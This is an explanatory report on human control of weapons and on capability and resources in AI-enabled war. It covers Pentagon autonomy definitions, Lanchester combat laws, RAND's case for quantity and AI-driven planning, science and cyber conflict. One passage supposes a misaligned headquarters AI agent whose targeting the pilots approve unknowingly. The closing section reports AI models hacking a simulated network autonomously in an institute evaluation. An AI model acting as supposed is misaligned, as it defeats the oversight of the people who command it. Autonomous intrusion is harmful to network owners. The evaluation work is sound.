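# Human control, capability and resources in war between states with advanced AI

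## What counts as human control of weapons, and what is advanced AI?

Military AI is software that does part of the thinking in war, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, steering weapons, matching guns to targets and drafting plans. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) traces the effort to build such systems from the Second World War to the drones and targeting software of Ukraine and Gaza. For most of that time, people made nearly all the decisions that mattered. That might change in a war between two states with much better AI. The outcome could then depend on how much each side left to its machines, as well as on the quality and number of those machines.

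Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most of the thinking that war requires, from reading intelligence to planning supply routes. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it would outplan a general staff roughly as a chess engine outplays a club player. Many arguments about future war require only advanced AI that plans as well as a good staff and much faster.

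It seems safest to call the leading AI systems of late 2026 close to advanced AI, but short of superintelligence. They write software, do research mathematics and work for hours as agents, which are programs that take a goal and carry out the steps towards it. They match or outperform skilled people at a good deal of desk work. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, models such as Claude and ChatGPT sift large amounts of data and help troops find likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war on Iran. Running a campaign against an enemy who adapts is a different task, and there is much less public evidence on how well these systems would do it.

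### When a weapon counts as autonomous

Much of the debate starts from the US Department of Defense's definition. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking. The definition depends on what the operator has to do, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

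A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets that an operator has picked out. The operator may pick out a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the weapon to attack it, but specifying a model of tank does not count as picking out a target. So a drone is semi-autonomous when its operator sends it after six particular tanks by a river, but autonomous when it patrols a valley with orders to hit any tank of that model.

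This also separates two things that people often run together, autonomy in flying and autonomy in choosing. A drone may find its way without satellite signals, dodge trees, keep its camera on a moving truck and home in by itself after jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds. Under the directive none of that makes it an autonomous weapon, so long as a person chose the truck. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe navigation assistance and automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. (Recognition is the one to watch. Software that draws a box round a truck for the pilot is not many steps away from software that attacks whatever is in the box.)

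The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons. When its 2023 directive came out, an official said that it prohibits no particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. The directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some classes are exempt, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the approval requirement can be waived in urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber tools.

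The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop". How much human judgment it requires depends almost entirely on the word "appropriate", which it does not define. A commander who decides at noon that only enemy tanks are in a valley, and then releases drones there for an hour, may well have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, and nothing in the text plainly rules that out.

The original directive of 2012 referred to intervention by "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The 2023 version refers only to "an operator", but this does not allow a machine to fill the role, because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

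### The dispute of 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one without releasing it. Public debate therefore still has to rely on the 2023 text.

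The dispute over its wording had begun months earlier. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the military's use of AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) charges that the memo apparently removed the requirement of appropriate human judgment. Meanwhile, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon, having drawn a red line at weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. In June, a defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

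The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. If it did, it would have little reason to set up an approval process for weapons that attack without further input from an operator. The official may have meant only that a person always switches the weapon on and is responsible for the result, which is a defensible but much weaker claim.

Analysts disagree about how to fix the definition. Bondar and Mande at CSIS find it too narrow, because people apply it to the drone while the choice of target is moving into the command software above the drone. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including such software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That seems right, but they add that the directive should then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and would include a program that routes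 ammunition trucks.

Tan (2026) takes a milder view in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and proposes updating the definitions. Tan observes that some weapons technically able to act alone count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person to choose the target. This matters in war because a force could start using such weapons autonomously as soon as its orders changed.

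According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keeps records of how it selected its targets. NOTUS criticised the bill for not spelling out what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions seem fair, because the draft lists the controls a machine must have but not how much a person must do with them. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's previous revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the coming update did not greatly worry him because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would still like Congress to write the human's central role into law. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. He asked Hegseth how the new directive would keep autonomous systems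 from hitting American troops, one of six questions his office made public (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026).

The usual phrase in international discussion is "meaningful human control". Official wording varies even among allies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British documents that use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", and NATO principles that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Control" sounds stricter than "judgment" because it suggests a continuing hold on the weapon, whereas a commander can judge in advance and walk away. Neither phrase comes with a test. In an essay on the future of war, Boyd and colleagues ask whether control must be continuous, present only during a strike, or already present when the system is manufactured, but they give no clear answer. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026),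 thought the vagueness suits those who deploy the weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

The official phrases settle little, so it is easier to look at what the person does. A person is *in* the loop if they must approve each attack, *on* the loop if they can only watch and veto, and *out* of the loop if they have no part once the weapon is active.

Both armies in Ukraine fly small drones that a pilot steers using the drone's camera, and these normally have people in the loop. CSIS counts three to six people involved in hitting one target with one such drone, including a pilot, a payload engineer and a commander who makes the final decision. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can have sailors on the loop. Once they activate it, it can fire by itself, and they can stop it if they are quick enough. Boyd and colleagues point out that it contains no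 AI in the modern sense. It has been in service for decades without causing much alarm.

A smart anti-ship mine has no human in the loop or on the loop once the crew has laid it and left. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, although a mine like this is one of the plainest cases of a weapon acting alone. Among drones, Russia's V2U comes closest, though the CSIS paper is not quite consistent about it, describing the V2U as fully autonomous but also saying that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing its strike.

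In Tan's account, "in the loop" roughly matches the directive's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" its operator-supervised ones. However, a fire-and-forget missile that locks on to its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they chose.

In this report, a human-directed force is an army in which a person approves each attack. An automated force is an army whose weapons choose and attack targets within orders that people or a planning system gave beforehand.

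### Four levels of control

The discussion so far has covered only the decision whether to attack a particular target now. The mission is set at a higher level and fixes the area, the kinds of target, the time allowed and the conditions for stopping. Armies already direct people this way through mission command, in which commanders set the aim and limits and subordinate units decide how to achieve the aim. The Pentagon's directive applies a similar rule to machines, requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or to break off or request human input.

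The level above the mission is the campaign, a series of missions with a larger goal, such as gaining control of the air. Boyd and colleagues describe an AI agent that is ordered to establish air superiority, breaks that goal into tasks and directs many systems to carry them out. The highest level is the decision to go to war or to use nuclear weapons, including in a second strike, which is a nuclear state's retaliation after an enemy has attacked it first. The Senate draft would forbid AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", though the Arms Control Association notes that it would not forbid using AI to choose the targets of nuclear weapons. Escalation, an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, can also come from shots and missions at lower levels, without a decision at the top and whether or not anyone intended it.

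A force can be automatic at one of these levels and human-directed at another. Suppose a colonel sends forty drones to destroy the missile launchers around an airfield, restricts them to an area ten kilometres wide and sets them to return by dawn. The drones find the launchers and attack without further human approval. The shots are automatic, but the mission is human-directed because the colonel chose the place, the kind of target and the time.

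Suppose instead that each of the forty drones attacking the airfield has a pilot who must approve its attack, but an AI agent at headquarters chooses the airfield as the night's objective and decides which launchers to hit first and which crews to send. No person has then decided what the night's fighting is for. The pilots could refuse a target that turned out to be an ambulance, but they could hardly tell whether destroying the launchers served their own side's plan. If the agent were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its operators didn't intend, the pilots might approve all forty attacks without noticing. This arrangement would pass even under the wider definition that CSIS proposes, because a human operator still steps in before each attack.

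### Capability and resources

Who makes the decisions is a separate matter from how good a side's machines are and how many it has. Capability is the quality of a side's individual AI systems and weapons. Resources are the quantities of weapons, factories, energy, materials, money and compute it has. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI.

The Pentagon has supplied an example, perhaps without meaning to. The project to build its new Autonomous Warfare Command takes its name from Agincourt, where in 1415 a smaller English army with longbows beat a larger French one. Hegseth told the story as a lesson in what cheap new weapons can do to expensive old ones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, added what he had left out: France won the war, around 1453. The longbow was capability and the bigger army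 was resources. Capability took the battle, and resources arguably took the war. (Only arguably, because French guns had improved a great deal by 1453.)

Capability and resources are harder to separate with AI than they were with longbows. Compute is a resource, but a state can use it to train a better model, which raises capability, or to run more copies of the model it has.

A war between two states with advanced AI therefore raises two questions. Can weapons that people direct compete with weapons that act automatically? And does better AI matter more than greater resources, perhaps enough to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or dominate all rivals? The answers may depend on each other. An army that waits for human approval might make up for the delay by using more weapons, if it has them, and how many it would need depends on how much more effective a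 better weapon is.

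## How far can better weapons make up for smaller numbers?

Most attempts to calculate how far quality can offset numbers go back to Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who published a series of articles in 1914 and later turned them into a book on aircraft in war. Taylor (1985), in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise*, singles out the part people still remember, the "n-square law", which calculates a force's fighting strength from its numbers and the fighting value of each unit. According to *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, the American naval officer Bradley Fiske had the idea at least ten years before Lanchester's book, in an essay that won a prize in 1905. The law suggests that better weapons do surprisingly little to make up for smaller numbers, and it underlies one of the main arguments that AI will favour large numbers of cheap drones.

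### The square law

Imagine two fleets of drones, A and B, in open sky. Every drone can see and reach every enemy drone, and neither side gets reinforcements. Each drone in fleet A destroys *a* enemy drones per minute, and each drone in fleet B destroys *b*. Each side's losses per minute are then the enemy's numbers times the enemy's kill rate. If dA/dt is the rate at which fleet A's numbers change, and dB/dt the same for fleet B:

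dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

As MacKay (2005) shows in *Lanchester combat models*, school calculus is enough to find the winner. Multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides are now −abAB, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

aA × dA/dt = bB × dB/dt

The left side is half the rate of change of aA², and the right side is half that of bB². The two quantities therefore fall at the same rate, and the gap between them, aA² − bB², stays constant throughout the battle. If the gap starts out positive, fleet A cannot be wiped out. The side with the larger product of kill rate and the square of its numbers wins, and the size of the gap determines how many survive.

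Numbers enter twice because an extra drone does two jobs. It adds its own fire, and it gives the enemy one more thing to shoot at, so the drones around it last longer. A deadlier drone only does the first job. (A tougher one lowers the enemy's kill rate, which has the same effect on the sum as raising one's own.)

To offset weapons that are several times as lethal as its own, a side therefore needs to outnumber the enemy by only the square root of that multiple. If 200 drones are each four times as lethal as the enemy's 401, their strength is 4 × 200², or 160,000. The enemy's strength is 401², or 160,801, so the enemy wins with about 28 drones left. The same arithmetic applies to anything else that lowers a kill rate. If waiting for a person's approval halved a force's kill rate, the force would need about 41 per cent more weapons to break even.

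### The linear law

Lanchester had a different law for hand-to-hand fighting. Only so many swordsmen can reach the enemy at once, so *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) treats such a battle as a series of one-on-one duels. Swordsmen three times as good as their opponents kill three for every one they lose, however many opponents are waiting to fight. A side's strength is therefore its kill rate times its numbers, rather than times the square of its numbers.

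Shelling a wood gives the same result for a different reason. The gunners know the enemy is among the trees but can't see anyone, so they spread their shells over the whole area. If the enemy doubles the troops in the wood, each shell hits twice as many. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, and aA − bB stays constant. MacKay adds that this kind of fire becomes less effective as the enemy spreads out.

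*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) follows the usual classification, applying linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire at visible targets. Which law applies matters a lot to a state choosing between good weapons and many weapons. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that a small increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting ability under the square law, but not under the linear law.

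### RAND's argument for quantity

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that AI removes human thinking as a limit on what either side can do. An air force would no longer run short of pilots, or a headquarters short of analysts. The study examines quantity against quality, hiding, command and cyber war, and concludes that the US military should look for ways to use AI that take advantage of large numbers. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary.

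The historical example is the Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which Germany flew in 1945 against the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the study, puts the jet at roughly nine times as lethal as the Mustang. By the square law, three Mustangs for every jet were enough to cancel that advantage. The RAND team suggests that no side can expect an advantage much larger than nine to one over a sophisticated opponent.

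AI can lower the price of combat aircraft. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and no pilot who takes years to train. An air force can store it like a missile and test it occasionally. RAND estimates that a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost about 4.7 times less than a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter. In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more in total to overcome better aircraft, but with robotic aircraft it might spend less.

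For the cost of one J-20, a state could buy 4.7 robots. Under the square law, the J-20 would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as deadly as one robot to justify its price. If it were nine times as deadly, three robots would match it for about 64 per cent of the money.

This is a strong argument if the inputs are right, but both are open to question. The ratio of 4.7 counts the cost of the aircraft but not of their missiles. If the J-20 costs 47 units, the robot costs 10, and each carries missiles worth 5, the ratio falls to about 3.5, and the lethality advantage it can offset falls from 22 to one to 12 to one. Including airfields and fuel would probably lower the ratio further.

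The ceiling of nine to one is harder to judge. Germany and the United States had engineers of broadly similar ability, but two states may not if only one of them has superintelligence. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, an Australian commentary on an earlier RAND analysis of an air war with China, discusses a larger advantage of 27 to one. Numbers still decided the result there, as the square law would suggest, because a side needs only about 5.2 times as many aircraft to offset that advantage.

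### 300 jets against 950 drones

ScienceBlog illustrates the finding with a battle between 300 autonomous jets and 950 cheap drones, in which the jets again have a nine-to-one advantage in quality. The result is much less secure than it looks.

If each drone has a kill rate of 1 and each jet a kill rate of 9, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The difference is 92,500, whose square root is about 304. So the drones destroy every jet and lose about 646 of their own, leaving about 304.

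The jets do most of their damage early. The drone side loses about 277 drones shooting down the first hundred jets, about 246 for the next hundred, and only 123 for the last hundred, because by then few jets are left to fire back and hundreds of drones are firing at them.

ScienceBlog describes the jets as able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one they lose, but in this model that is true only when the two sides are equal in number. Against 950 drones, the jets start by killing 2.8 for each loss and average about 2.2 over the battle. If they killed nine for each loss throughout, the linear law would apply and the jets would win instead of losing, destroying all 950 drones for the loss of about 106 jets.

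The drones' margin is also thin. With 900 drones, the two sides would wipe each other out exactly, so the jets win if 51 of the 950 are missing from the fight. A surprise attack that destroyed 51 drones before the rest could respond would be enough. CSBA, a Washington think tank, argues in *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* that scarce, sophisticated weapons also inflict "virtual attrition", reducing an enemy's effectiveness without destroying anything. If the threat of the jets led the other side to keep 51 drones back to guard its airfields, the effect on the battle would be the same as losing them.

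Timing matters even more. MacKay shows that a side which can split the enemy into equal groups and fight them one after another divides the enemy's strength by the number of groups. If the drones arrive in two waves of 475, the jets win with about 200 of their 300 left. Fast aircraft that can choose when to fight and when to leave have a fair chance of splitting the enemy in this way, and slow drones have less chance of preventing it.

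MacKay also considers a small, technologically superior force surrounded by targets. The small force always has something to shoot at, but in effect only one attacker at a time can shoot at each defender, so the larger force cannot use its full numbers. With the numbers from the RAND example, about 229 drones remain under MacKay's equations when half the jets are gone, compared with 543 under the square law. From that point, the jets would win even if the rest of the battle followed the square law.

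So when 300 jets fight 950 drones, either side can win, even if the jets' advantage in quality stays at nine to one. The drones win if they can all find and reach the jets at once. Otherwise they may well lose.

### How well the laws fit real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American marines took from Japan in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 reanalysis in which the square law accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the data, but this is not conclusive because the linear law accounts for 90 per cent. The classic test of 1954 also relied on daily figures for American troops, so it is a weaker check on what happened to the Japanese. And Iwo Jima was about as close to Lanchester's assumptions as a real battle gets, with two forces confined to a small island.

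Liang and colleagues report that none of the basic laws fitted the daily losses at Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. Splitting the battle into phases and weighting different kinds of forces did not make the laws fit. The kill rates seemed to change during the battle, probably with the terrain and each side's tactics.

MacKay thinks we should expect the model to fit poorly, because it describes a constant, tactically blind slaughter, and people in the middle of one don't keep good records. Good records are more likely to describe a string of small engagements. That is a fair defence of the model as a teaching tool, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the square law to choose between fighters.

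A more flexible approach is to estimate the power to which numbers count from battle data, instead of fixing it at one or two. MacKay reports an analysis by Hartley of a range of battles, in which a side's losses rose with the enemy's numbers to the power 0.45 and with its own numbers to the power 0.75, so big armies lost more people partly because of their own size. In MacKay's formula, this makes strength grow with numbers to the power 0.7, which is lower than even the linear law's power of one. Using this lower power changes RAND's figures a lot.

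| How strength grows with numbers | Lethality that 4.7 to 1 in numbers offsets | Numbers needed to offset 9 to 1 in lethality |
|---|---|---|
| Square law (power 2) | 22 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Linear law (power 1) | 4.7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Hartley's fit (power 0.7) | 3 to 1 | 23 to 1 |

The bottom row is uncertain. Different battles yield very different powers, and MacKay concludes that models of this type are of little use for predicting a particular battle. The 22 in the top row is no better established, and it is the most favourable of the three figures for cheap weapons.

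*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey Lanchester's square law, although Lanchester meant the law to apply there and RAND applies it there. Air combat behaves differently for attackers and defenders. An outnumbered defender does better to disperse its aircraft and commit them sparingly than to mass them, which the paper relates to the Battle of Britain and the Falklands. Those campaigns were fought by human pilots. Swarms of robots may be able to concentrate in ways that squadrons never could, and RAND's case for numbers depends on something like that being true.

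The equations also leave out much of what commanders spend their time on. A side with longer-ranged missiles can fire for a while without reply, and during that time the enemy's kill rate is zero however many weapons it has. Terrain can also give one side an advantage. In MacKay's example, tanks at the edge of a wood take aim while the enemy has to fire blindly at the trees, so each side's losses follow a different law. How far AI helps the hider or the finder could matter more than any price ratio.

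### Precise mass

Much of the old case for quality rested on accuracy. According to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024), fewer than 20 per cent of bombs in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. Guided weapons were far more accurate, but they were so expensive that the United States chose to own fewer of them. Commercial satellites, cheap guidance and better software have since made accuracy affordable, so a state can now have precise weapons in large numbers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomy directive, calls this "precise mass".

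Ukraine, whose economy ranks 57th in the world, could produce four million drones a year by late 2024 and was reportedly losing ten thousand a month. Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones at Ukraine, which has shot down a high percentage of them. Horowitz and Schwartz think an attacker can still afford a success rate of 10 or 20 per cent, because the missiles used against the drones often cost many times as much as the drones.

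If a cheap drone hits what it aims at, the expensive weapon's advantage in lethality shrinks, which strengthens the case for quantity whether or not the square law holds. Against a target with a limited number of interceptors, numbers can matter even more than the square law implies. Suppose a warship can shoot down ten missiles in one attack. Twelve missiles score two hits and twenty-four score fourteen, so doubling the attack multiplies the damage by seven.

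Horowitz and Schwartz still don't want to give up expensive weapons. Submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive any number of precise drones if the enemy can't locate them. They recommend a mixture, in which cheap systems overwhelm the defences and stealthy ones attack the main target. That seems more sensible than relying on either kind alone, though they offer no formula for how much of each to buy.

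### Skill and the 1991 Gulf War

A deeper problem with any calculation of this kind is that it treats lethality as a property of the weapon. The 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, suggests that lethality depends heavily on what the enemy does.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition sent in 795,000 troops and lost 240. Prewar forecasts used the best methods available, but even the closest published one put losses too high by a factor of three. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) argues that neither American technology nor a feeble enemy, the usual explanations, is enough on its own to explain such low losses.

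Biddle's main case is a tank battle in a sandstorm, at a map line called 73 Easting. A small American force attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in prepared positions. It destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of its own 68 to Iraqi fire. On the square law, this result implies an American advantage in lethality of very roughly 95 to one. The Iraqis lost even though they had the larger force and fought back. They stayed at their guns as American tanks drove past, and they later counterattacked.

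Technology is not a complete explanation either. US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights and modern armour of the Army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had almost always lost to a highly practised opponent with simulated Soviet-made T-72s, the type that the Republican Guard used.

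Biddle proposes that technology and skill multiply each other. The Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The mounds gave away every position from thousands of metres away and did not stop tank shells. The forward observation posts sent back no warning, so many crews were probably out of their vehicles when the attack began. Thermal sights and powerful guns allowed the attackers to exploit these mistakes and massacre the defenders. The same mistakes would have led to far fewer losses against older weapons.

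Biddle could test this, because researchers had rebuilt 73 Easting minute by minute in a computer simulation and could run it again with changes.

| Iraqi mistakes | Change on the US side | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | None | 2 |
| No warning | None | 5 |
| Poor positions | None | About 2 |
| Neither | None | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
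| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Attackers strung out on the approach | More than 25 |

In the fourth row, the Americans keep every advantage in equipment, but two corrections on the Iraqi side raise US losses from two vehicles to almost 50 and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. The Americans go from destroying 43 vehicles for each one they lose to destroying about 0.6, a roughly seventyfold change. The reason is that a dug-in tank stays below ground until its crew sees something, so thermal sights have nothing to pick up at long range and the fight happens at close quarters.

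This is one battle in flat desert, and Biddle accepts that a simulation can't replace observation of real events. Biddle also thinks it unlikely that several modest causes simply added up, but doesn't rule it out. Still, the pattern in the table is hard to explain by technology alone or by numbers alone. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change much less in a war between equally skilled ones.

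For two states with advanced AI, the question is then whether their AI systems are equally good at using forces. RAND roughly assumes that human thinking no longer limits either side. If both sides therefore have planners that never forget to dig in or post a lookout, neither makes the mistakes that allowed 73 Easting, better equipment matters less, and RAND's preference for numbers looks reasonable. But if one side's AI is clearly better at spotting and exploiting mistakes, Biddle's argument suggests results far more lopsided than nine to one, and that a smaller force could beat a much larger one without better weapons.

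AI would also make skill easier to reproduce. Training a good tank crew is slow, which is one reason high quality has usually meant small numbers. Software can be copied for almost nothing, so 950 cheap drones could be operated as skilfully as 300 expensive jets. But the drones would also share the same flaws. A flaw in the program that controls how a drone hides would expose every drone that runs it, whereas an Iraqi commander who piled up sand exposed one brigade.

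## Could superior intelligence win a war outright?

The 1991 Gulf War also appears in one of the best-known arguments that AI could decide a war by itself. In the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner took the coalition's victory as evidence that a technological lead of twenty or thirty years can settle a conflict almost at once, and argued that the first state to build superintelligence would soon have a lead at least that large. In "AI 2027", a scenario published the following year by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American company is only months ahead of a Chinese one. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites both works for the idea that even a small initial lead could bring a decisive advantage.

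A lead of months could become a much larger gap in capability if AI takes over AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how each generation of AI helps to build a better one, and how the systems can also copy themselves. If capability doubles every year, a state that is six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. The rival still reaches that level six months later, or perhaps sooner if it has good spies, so the value of the lead depends on what the leader can do before then.

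A state with superior AI might shut down its rival's networks, field weapons that the rival's scientists have not thought of, or watch every ship and vehicle the rival owns. It might also plan better, which needs the least new equipment.

### Planning further ahead

Pruet and colleagues measure a planner by its horizon, the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably judge the consequences with the time, computing power and noisy information it has. Many operations contain traps, moves that look good at first but turn bad some number of decisions later. Their standard example is the reorganisation of supply lines.

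Suppose a retreating army leaves a port lightly defended. Capturing it shortens the attacker's supply line, which speeds resupply and allows a deeper advance. By the seventh decision, the attacker has closed its old depots and brings all its fuel through one channel, which the defender prepared months earlier to block. The attacker's staff would have to look seven decisions ahead to see the trap and leave the port alone, because taking it looks like the better choice through the sixth.

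An extra step of foresight may therefore add nothing until it takes a side's planning horizon past the depth of typical traps. Pruet and colleagues expect jumps in what a side can do at that point. If the enemy doesn't take the port, the defender has lost little, so a side with the longer horizon can set many traps and wait for one to work.

Planning further ahead takes much more computing power. If each decision offers ten serious options, each extra step multiplies the number of sequences to examine by ten, so ten times the computing power adds only about one step to a brute-force search. Good judgment about which options to ignore adds more, as it does in chess programs. Prediction errors also limit how far ahead a planner can usefully look. A planner that predicts each step correctly 90 per cent of the time gets a whole seven-step sequence right about 48 per cent of the time, and a fourteen-step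 sequence about 23 per cent. A chess engine has exact information about where every piece is and what each move will do, which is one reason superhuman chess is weak evidence for superhuman generalship.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time, because armies at war learn to be unpredictable. Game theorists call it a mixed strategy when a player chooses at random among several moves, with set odds. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has one reserve force. The attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the reserve is in the wrong place and 20 per cent if it is in the right place. If the defender places the reserve by tossing a coin, even the most intelligent attacker can find no pattern in the tosses, so its chance of success is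 the average of the two, 50 per cent, whichever direction it picks.

Choosing at random doesn't protect the defender for long. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), claims only that a random choice stays hidden until the order goes out. After that, trucks start moving, and the attacker's sensors may detect them.

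Weisiger's historical case is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but its plan was still enormously risky. If the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes, they could have encircled the German army. A superhuman planner might have picked the best gamble available, but it could still have lost.

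The two arguments conflict only in part, because they make different assumptions about what the defender can foresee. A coin toss protects a defender who knows that the choices are north and south, but not one attacked from a direction it hasn't considered. The port works as a trap because one staff can't foresee the sequence that closes it. Weisiger's point is therefore most convincing in a long war, in which both sides have learned each other's options. Planning depth would matter most in the first weeks, or just after one side introduces something new.

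Modern armies disperse, hide, and give up ground to gain time, so even a planner that sees everything may be unable to avoid heavy losses. Weisiger thinks an AI could find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but that those losses may still be substantial. Enemies also adapt. In Ukraine, both armies responded to drones by investing in jammers and simple netting. Because each side attacks whatever is hurting it most, no weapon survives for long near the front, and even the side with the superior AI has to keep replacing its machines.

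### New weapons from faster science

OpenAI's main example of accelerated science is the hunt for submarines. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years of research would then produce a century's progress, so in 2040 the field would reach the level otherwise expected in about 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's planned service.

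Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that the factor of ten is a supposition, but they give a reason to take it seriously. Superconductors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, and AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be much easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough when they wrote in February 2026.

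A scientific discovery also has to be turned into a working system. A sensor that could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away would cover about 314 square kilometres. The oceans cover roughly 360 million square kilometres, so monitoring all of them would take more than a million sensors. An attacker could concentrate on likely patrol areas, but it would still have to build, place and power a vast network. The state whose submarines it wanted to find would probably see this happening, and could use AI too, to design quieter submarines and better decoys.

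Fearon points out, using drone swarms as an example, that even if an AI has a brilliant design, people still have to set up factories and production lines, then make thousands of further decisions before an army can use the result. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Advanced AI could help with much of this work, and robots might eventually do more of it, so the delay between design and use could shrink, but it seems unlikely to disappear within six months.

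### Cyberattack and defence

Attacking software doesn't require a factory. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects some of AI's earliest and largest effects to be in cyber conflict because everything in it is already digital, so developers can train an AI on the same kind of task it will later perform. It is unsettled whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict, and Lohn found nine arguments for each side in the existing literature.

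The evidence favouring attackers grew stronger in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in. No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess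 their resilience.

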